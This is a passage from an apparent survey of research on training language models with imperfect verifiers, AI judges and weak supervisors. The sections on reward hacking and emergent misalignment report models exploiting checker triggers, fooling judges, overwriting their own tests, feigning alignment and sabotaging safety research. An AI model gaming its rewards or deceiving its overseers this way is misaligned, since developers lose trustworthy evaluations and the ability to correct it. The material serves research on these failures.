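| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. The collapse was surprisingly complete for a J so close to zero, possibly because the training software gave no reward to answers that ran past the length limit. If the failing model wrote longer answers, this rule would have added false negatives and pushed J down further.

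Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect the rate of learning but not its "fate", meaning that a noisy run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as a clean one. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they stopped every run after two passes. At that point, the run with a J of 0.7 had made 73% of the clean run's gain. For a developer with a fixed training budget, this delay would mean lower accuracy.

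The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite this as support for their theory, but the result they refer to concerns late training and implies that false negatives do more harm. Their general formula does fit the experiment, because the model was wrong most of the time throughout. At 13% accuracy, the formula predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with 70% false negatives as with 70% false positives. For a model that is already right 90% of the time, it predicts faster learning with the false positives.

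### Flipping whole groups and single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, sampling 16 answers per problem and rewarding each answer by the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they randomly chose whether to invert every test result for all 16 answers. Inverting the results gave the best answers the lowest rewards.

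The table shows the percentage of tests passed on 90 other problems near the end of training. The untrained model scored 48.7%.

| Groups flipped | J | Late score | Difference from clean training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 89.0 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
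| 50% | 0 | 35.5 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Flipping up to 20% of groups reduced performance by less than one point on average, but the intervals are consistent with a loss of almost three points, and a larger one at the lowest rate tested. The intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of 90 problems.

Plesner and colleagues' model lost little at a J of 0.6, while Rad and colleagues' model lost more than a quarter of its gain at a J of 0.7. The amount of practice probably explains much of this difference. At 48 problems per step, Plesner and colleagues' model had trained on each problem about 33 times by the late evaluations, compared with twice for Rad and colleagues' model. That much repetition gives a slower learner time to catch up. If 20% of rewards were flipped, the flipped rewards would almost never outnumber the true ones on any problem, but at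 40% they would on about one problem in eight.

Flipping single answers did more harm than flipping whole groups at the same rate. These are the final scores with 10% flips:

| What was flipped | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| Whole groups | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| All test results for single answers | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Single test results | 85.2 | 86.4 |

The last two rows come from only one or two runs per model, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. J is 0.8 in all three noisy conditions, so J alone doesn't determine the result.

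GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Flipping the supervisor's verdict on every answer in a group exactly reverses every advantage, so the model takes a step backwards. If this happens to 10% of groups, those backward steps cancel another 10%, leaving 80% of the signal. Flipping the verdicts on single answers instead changes how the answers in a group rank against each other.

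Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is correct, and rewards are 1 or 0. A perfect supervisor gives the correct answer an advantage of +3.87. If the supervisor reverses every reward in 10% of groups, the correct answer's average advantage falls to +3.10. If it instead reverses each answer's reward independently with 10% probability, one or two wrong answers usually earn the reward too, and the average falls to about +2.28.

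Groups with no correct answer add to the damage when the supervisor's judgements are flipped one by one. This rewards at least one wrong answer in 81% of such groups, and the update then favours the wrong answers that were rewarded. These updates average out over many groups, but they make training less steady. Flipping the judgements for a whole group together is harmless because all the rewards remain equal.

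Real checkers seldom flip every verdict in a group of answers. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the errors of matching programs do cluster within groups, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers, perhaps partly because the answers share a difficult question. But a program that can't recognise a correct answer rejects the wrong answers too, so every reward is zero and the generator learns nothing from the question rather than getting worse.

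Plesner and colleagues also varied false positives and false negatives separately, but their design can't show which do more harm because they applied each error to a whole group of answers at once. A false positive alone gave every answer full reward, and a false negative alone gave every answer none, so either way every answer in the group got the same reward and there was nothing to compare.

### Wrong answer keys that match the model's mistakes

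If the answer key for a question is wrong, a supervisor that relies on it makes the same error every time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a particularly harmful case, in which the key contains a wrong answer that the model itself tends to give.

Zhu and Kang began with the wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used as rewards in "Spurious Rewards". Training on these had seemed to give Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the benefit of training on true answers. But some of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because many math problems have several valid answers or several ways to write one. To remove these, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, then used a program and an AI judge to compare them with the supposedly wrong ones. Finally, they checked 100 examples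 by hand and found no errors.

When the same model trained on the 12,769 remaining problems, all with wrong answer keys, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, an easier competition. These scores were no better than after training that rewarded only the answer's format. The average loss across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained entirely on wrong keys also solved fewer problems than it did before this training.

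J averaged over the whole dataset doesn't reveal this kind of damage. Suppose 20% of the answer keys are wrong, and each wrong key matches 30% of the model's wrong answers to its question. Over the whole dataset, the false negative rate is about 20% and the false positive rate about 6%, so J is high, at about 0.74. But on the questions with wrong keys, the supervisor rejects every correct answer and accepts 30% of the wrong ones, so J is −0.3. More training on those questions makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer in the key.

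Zhu and Kang's measurements fit this account. The model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its outputs also became less varied. Test performance peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, whereas training on correct keys kept helping until about step 600.

When every key was wrong, J was negative on every question, but test accuracy didn't collapse as it did for Rad and colleagues. This is probably because the model learns a mistake on only one question from each wrong key, while useful habits, such as putting the answer in the required box, help on all of them. Keys made of random integers did much more damage, leaving the model well below its untrained accuracy. This is harder to explain, since the model should seldom match such a key. But GRPO gives a lone match in a group of 16 an advantage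 of +3.87, so even rare lucky guesses could have a strong effect.

### What explains the conflicting results

Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error explains much of the disagreement over whether imperfect supervision is "good enough" or "destructive". Random flips change each time the generator attempts a problem, so true rewards outnumber false ones over time. A wrong answer key gives the generator the same false target on every attempt. A developer therefore can't apply the 20% result from Plesner and colleagues to a dataset in which 20% of the answer keys are wrong.

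Training conditions explain some of the remaining differences. *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training ran for a fixed number of passes, with a penalty for moving away from the original model and without GRPO's usual clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about six points. The penalty also matters, because training settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull towards the original model. Random errors lower J, which weakens only the pull of the reward. In Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors therefore lower the final accuracy when there is such a penalty, and longer training doesn't remove the loss.

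Some results still don't fit the theory. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it had been before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. An 81% accurate judge would normally have a J well above zero, so the weaker judges' errors were probably not random. The generator may also learn to produce the errors that a judge accepts, which random flips can't reproduce.

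Persistent supervisor errors don't always harm the trained model. In the study of MBPP's incomplete tests, training on the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but didn't change accuracy on held-out problems.

The range of models is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen's apparent tolerance of supervisor error on MATH-500 may be partly due to its having already seen some of the problems.

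### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows both error rates, the formula for the expected reward can be turned round:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false positive rate) / J

The "backward" correction removes the bias that supervisor errors introduce into rewards. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, J (one minus both error rates) is 0.6, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. However, the correction amplifies the randomness in rewards, and when J is 0.1 it multiplies every difference between them by ten. Developers apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it, because shifting and rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

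*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also derives a "forward" correction, which reweights the updates so that their average direction matches that of training on true rewards. This correction requires only the false negative rate, which the method estimates during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the matching program's rejections.

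Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* estimates error rates from a set of labelled answers, and its corrections raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points. Leaving errors uncorrected can also harm abilities outside the training task. In one experiment, a small Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

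These methods assume the supervisor errs at the same rates on every question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true share of wrong keys, 50%, and it still did no better than ordinary GRPO. The correction adjusts for how often keys are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones. Four other variants of GRPO, designed to make training more stable or less biased, did no better either. All five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct keys.

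### Rechecking rejected answers

Sending only a matching program's rejections to a second checker, as Huang and colleagues did, also helps in training. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised scores by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. *TinyV*, which uses a second checker with 1.5 billion parameters, raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

A second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it reduces false negatives but risks adding false positives. Suppose a matching program accepts no wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, giving a J of 0.90. A second checker that accepts 80% of the rejected correct answers but also 10% of the wrong ones would cut false negatives to 2% and raise false positives to 10%, lowering J to 0.88. *TinyV*'s gains suggest that its model had a better balance between the two errors than this, but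 *TinyV* doesn't report the model's false positive rate.

A more accurate checker also doesn't guarantee a much better generator. The trained verifier xVerify was far more accurate than a standard matching program, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

### Cleaning the labels

Correcting rewards or checking outputs a second time against the same answer key will not fix errors in the key. Zhu and Kang tested correcting the data itself, using 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They found and corrected errors in 372 of the examples.

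They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version, and tested them on questions with independently corrected answers. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the original ones. Using the forward correction with the original examples didn't reliably improve accuracy, and left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected examples.

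This is strong evidence for cleaning labels when most of them are faulty. The gain would probably be smaller for a typical mathematics dataset, since performance fell by only 1.5 points with 10% of the answer keys wrong, even when the wrong answers matched the model's own mistakes. Correcting labels by hand also becomes expensive for datasets with tens of thousands of examples, especially when each correction needs an expert.

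Developers can reduce the work of repairing a supervisor by looking for its worst faults first. In the study of MBPP's incomplete tests, checking 16 answers per task before training predicted which tests would reward wrong programs, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false positives. The repairs made the reward more accurate but didn't improve the generator, because the false positives hadn't lowered its accuracy on held-out problems.

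## What happens when a system learns to fool its supervisor?

The faulty MBPP tests that rewarded wrong programs did little harm because the generator did not learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of these false positives did not grow over 800 training steps. Other kinds of false positives become more common during training because the generator learns to produce whatever triggers them. This is reward hacking, in which a generator earns reward through outputs that the supervisor accepts but its designer did not want.

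### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a supervisor accepts every correct answer, but also any answer that contains a certain phrase, the *trigger*. At first, 20% of the generator's answers are correct, and 5% of both its correct and its wrong answers contain the trigger. The supervisor therefore accepts 5% of wrong answers, and J is 0.95. If these errors were random, the supervisor would keep accepting 5% of wrong answers, and training would go almost as well as with a perfect supervisor.

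Here, though, a wrong answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while the average is 0.24, so training makes such answers more likely, just as it does correct ones. The phrase can spread faster than correct answers because it works on every question, whereas getting more answers right requires improving at the task. Once every answer contains the phrase, the supervisor accepts everything, so J is zero and the generator stops learning.

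In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and planted different errors in the program. They then measured how often each model answered correctly on 500 new sums.

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
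| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Accuracy plateaued when the trigger was "Certainly" but collapsed when it was "python". Even with 16 attempts at each sum, Qwen found the correct answer to only 4.0% of the sums, down from 86.2% before training. The models usually followed "Certainly" with an ordinary worked solution, so they went on calculating. They followed "python" with code they could not run and then an invented result, so rewarding that word taught them to invent results instead of calculating.

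Egashira and colleagues captured this difference in a measure they call *conditional advantage*. It is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect supervisor, so it is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

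| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse, while rarer ones usually disappeared as correct answers without them became more frequent. Phrases that appeared with correct answers spread and caused a plateau, even if they were rare at first.

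### When a generator exploits an error

A generator can learn to exploit a supervisor's error only if it produces the text that triggers the error often enough to be rewarded for it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word during training and learned as well as it would have from a perfect checker. Earlier training can make a model more likely to produce a trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite the tests that judged their programs. Six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance then collapsed.

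Models also exploit the trigger only when it earns more reward than trying to answer correctly. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, neither model exploited it. At 80%, training slowed greatly, and Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to the trigger's low conditional advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because the conditional advantage was just as low when the checker always accepted the trigger and the models collapsed. A trigger that is rewarded half the time earns more on average than trying to answer correctly if the model is right 20% of the time, but less if it is right 85% of the time. The outcome probably depends on whether the model improves at the task before it learns to rely on the trigger.

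The supervisor's initial error rate is a poor guide to how well training will go, because the generator is rewarded for avoiding false negatives and for repeating false positives. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, by accepting only those that were too high or only those that were too low. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. In another test, the checker rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally.

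These experiments used planted errors in a single arithmetic task. The same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter model, so it isn't limited to small models. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also reports that results depend on the starting point, even when the supervisor stays the same. From one starting point, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout training, while from another, both rose throughout. The generator's early outputs included some hacks in both cases.

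### The rise and fall of true quality

Researchers measured a similar effect in reward models before most developers used automatic checks of correctness. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer could optimise an imperfect reward before the answers got worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a generator against one of the smaller models, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

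The smaller model's score kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve using *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how far the generator's outputs have moved from their original distribution:

- Best-of-N: true quality = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the original quality at d = α/β. If a better reward model halved β without changing α, the generator could move twice as far before the peak, and the peak would be twice as high. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results from selecting among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the result of selecting among up to 60,000.

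Random noise in the scores doesn't easily explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Half of any rise in the score is then real, so true quality improves more slowly than the score but never declines. A decline means either that the noise doesn't follow a bell curve or that the highest-scoring answers share a feature that the reward model overrates.

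Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. Unexpectedly, a larger generator did not overoptimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although this may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a generator directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so developers can't use their formulas to calculate how many more would prevent a decline.

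### Hacked judges and step verifiers

AI judges can be fooled in many ways because they respond to wording as well as correctness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K problems with rewards from a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 65% of wrong answers at the start and 92% at the end.

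A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, still accepted 55% of the errors, so the errors were not specific to the original judge. Training against the panel didn't solve the problem either. However, Zhou suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, which partly explains why they solved so few of these easy problems. Low accuracy matters here because if a generator were right 95% of the time, its acceptance rate could exceed its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

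Gupta and Joshi collect other cases, some more extreme. In one training run, 94% of the generator's outputs became the same stock phrase. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on MATH problems collapsed, mostly into outputs with no answer. These judges had accepted some meaningless outputs from the start, and training made such outputs common. A more capable judge does not always help. In one study, the generator learned to fool judges of every size that didn't reason before giving a verdict. Judges that did reason led it to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true quality. In creative writing, those answers won 89.6% of comparisons, so a developer relying on that measure would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

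Step verifiers can fail in the same way when their scores become the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that training with one such reward lowered a model's GSM8K accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another experiment, 43% of the gain in a step verifier's reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased the generator's answers, so that share of the gain depended on how the answers were worded.

Individual hacks are usually hard to identify because nobody knows each output's true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks whose rules a program can check exactly at every step, then weakening the verifier in controlled ways. Compared with training on exact rewards, training with one verifier that accepted too much reduced the true reward in every replication run, and most of the reductions were statistically significant. A second lenient verifier with a different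 design reduced the true reward even more.

### Rubrics that stop measuring quality

A fixed rubric gives the generator the same targets at every step, and many rubrics share general criteria such as "well organised". A generator can learn to satisfy such a criterion on every question by starting each answer with a neat summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked this during training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by grading answers against rubrics, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to separate test questions. On medical questions, Qwen3-8B's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 percentage points from its peak.

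If one judge were merely stricter than the other, its whole curve would be lower, but it would not fall while the other rose. The stronger judge's errors might still change as the answers change, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers and found that they had become less varied and more like templates.

A better judge delays or prevents some of this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of leading models 76–82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time. The generator trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 with a quality score of 0.293, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, with a score of 0.316. But their comparisons without the rubric showed that even a good judge can't reward qualities the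 rubric omits.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking may also affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*.

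In one experiment, researchers gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through extra training on invented documents, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in developing its models. The model learned to cheat on the tests, and in separate evaluations it also pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Three measures reduced this wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt says that cheating is acceptable. The success of inoculation prompting is usually explained by the idea that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with disobedience or bad intentions.

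*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the experiment with four open models because outsiders can't examine Anthropic's models or training tasks. When the prompt described the available cheats but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. The wider misbehaviour appeared much less consistently. In the worst runs with these prompts, misalignment rates averaged across six tests were between 4.0% and 6.4%.

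Training on invented documents produced higher rates in some runs, up to 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, in which an AI trading assistant could expand its role by framing a colleague for a violation. One model did so 65% of the time. Two of the models had become more misaligned after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so cheating did not cause all of the effect in this setting.

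*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The 103 programming problems had deliberately incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose alongside cheating in the runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in the others. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that hadn't learned to cheat, although Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from it. The different models and tasks may explain this disagreement, but neither study isolates the cause.

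Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents, so its stated view of cheating was a poor guide to how it would behave after further training.

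### Repairing the supervisor

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. The evidence for other defences comes only from fixed sets of answers, which can't show whether a generator will find a new error to exploit once the old one is removed.

Developers can collect outputs that fool an AI judge and train the judge to reject them. In one of the seven studies, this cut the false positives during training from an average of 655 per run to 42, and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found triggers that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. The study used only one combination of generator and judge. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a simpler fix. After an agent learned to exploit the judge that rewarded it, adding a general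 check of its outputs' style stopped the exploit in later runs.

Repairs to tests and other programs work best when they target errors that the generator can learn to exploit. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to true accuracies that differed by as much as 38 percentage points. One reason is that a model uses the same parameters for every question, so a shortcut it learns on one can spread to others. Gupta and Joshi report that making the automatic graders of AI agents harder to exploit cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at their tasks. That result came from an evaluation, so it doesn't show what would happen if agents were trained against the repaired graders.

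If the generator can change its own tests, the direct fix is to block its access to them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that tried another approach, which was to identify a pattern of activity inside the model associated with shortcuts and reduce the reward for answers that showed it. The small model Phi-4-mini then cheated in 24.9% of attempts instead of 99.9%, but it still solved only 12.0% of the programming problems.

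### Using a trusted check occasionally

Sometimes a developer has a reliable supervisor that is too expensive to use on every answer. Egashira and colleagues tested whether using one occasionally would help in their arithmetic task. In the cases that had led to a plateau, using a perfect checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to restore improvement, though improvement was slower than in clean training. In the case that had led to collapse, the checker was needed on every second step.

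The generator usually kept producing the trigger. When every answer contains it, the faulty checker accepts them all and gives no training signal. On the other steps, the perfect checker still rewards only correct answers, so the generator can learn to answer correctly while including the trigger. With "python", the faulty checker reinforces a habit that conflicts with correct work, so the occasional steps with the perfect checker have more to undo.

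Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one they used for training. Replacing the training judge with the stronger one on every tenth step would make judging about 2.9 times as expensive, and doing so on every second step would make it 10.5 times as expensive.

### Varying the rubric and watching true quality

Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The supervisor grades all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so comparisons between them stay fair. A shortcut that depends on one criterion then earns a less reliable reward, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

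Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens this protection. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria as a block, which gave better results at the same overall removal rate.

Rubric dropout, which removes some of the grading criteria during training, was tested on Qwen3 models of three sizes in medicine and science. For the 8-billion-parameter model, removing half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine at that rate, but gained 1.7 points when only 30% of the criteria were removed. Quality still fell after its peak with dropout, though in science the 8-billion-parameter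 model lost 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

Stopping training at the peak would have worked better than using dropout. Without dropout, the same model reached 31.2% in medicine and 67.5% in science before it declined, higher than its late averages with dropout. These peaks are slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues identified them on the same questions they used to report the scores. But the gap in science is about ten points, so a developer who can regularly run an independent test should probably use it to decide when to stop, even when training with dropout.

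Such a test needs a measure of quality that the generator hasn't learned to fool, such as an answer key or a review by someone with enough time to check the evidence. Another AI judge is less reliable, since Zhou's generator produced errors that judges from other model families also accepted.

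## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger system?

Testing quality independently requires a person or model that can tell good answers from bad, which gets harder as generators improve and their mistakes become less obvious. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers kept up for a while by using more computation for their verifier. But a system may eventually write proofs or programs that no available person or model can reliably judge, and its developers would then have to train it on verdicts from a less able supervisor. In experiments, models trained this way often outperform their supervisors.

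### How a student can outperform its supervisor

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 100 correct solutions of a similar kind and wrongly marks 30 of them as incorrect. If nothing distinguishes those 30 from the others, the student can't learn which they are. Its best prediction for every solution of this kind is "correct", with 70% confidence, so it judges all 100 correctly, although its supervisor was right about only 70. But if the 30 are the longest solutions, the student can learn that long solutions are incorrect, and it will repeat the mistake on new ones.

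The student also has to recognise that correctness is what the 100 solutions have in common. A model that already understands the mathematics can do this, so the labels only have to show it which of its abilities to use.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested how a supervisor's errors affect its student, using a simplified student that learned to judge answers to science questions. The student barely outperformed its supervisor when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. It became much more accurate than its labels when the researchers kept the number of errors the same but placed the errors at random.

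*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests a related reason why pretrained models may correct some errors in their feedback. If a model already represents the intended behaviour clearly, adopting that behaviour may be simpler than learning it along with a list of the supervisor's mistakes. This is a conjecture, and it too would fail for mistakes that follow a simple rule.

### The founding experiment

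Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to study how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. No system was yet generally more capable than people, so they used a small model in place of the person and a large one in place of the system. Their models shared GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest.

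For each task, they trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels for half of the data. This was the weak supervisor, and it then labelled the other half.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Its score was the ceiling.

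Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

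The tasks were 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and *reward modelling*, in which it predicted which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Letting the student disagree: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
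| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% in some cases with a small gap | Training through two models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies: 10 to 20 points more |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination. But the chess results are less encouraging than they look, because a model can already play some chess before this training. Some students with much weaker supervisors chose worse moves than the same model did with no training on puzzles.

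Reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants, and it had the worst results, partly because students gradually learned their supervisors' errors. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Combining this stopping point with training on the replies beforehand would have recovered 30% to 40% of the gap.

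### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, even if the student is right. Burns and colleagues' remedy, the *confidence loss*, trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own verdict:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's verdict, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. This moves the student's estimate slightly down from 90%, whereas ordinary training would pull it towards 20%. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns from the labels what the task is.

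On the language questions, students trained with the confidence loss copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels. Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with ordinary training.

The confidence loss reinforces the student's existing opinions, much as majority-vote rewards do, so it can help only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues also chose the rounding point so that half of each batch counted as correct. This suited their data, which they had balanced that way, but a developer may not know what share of answers is correct. They say the method is practical only for tasks with a small number of possible answers. That rules out tasks such as writing an essay or a program.

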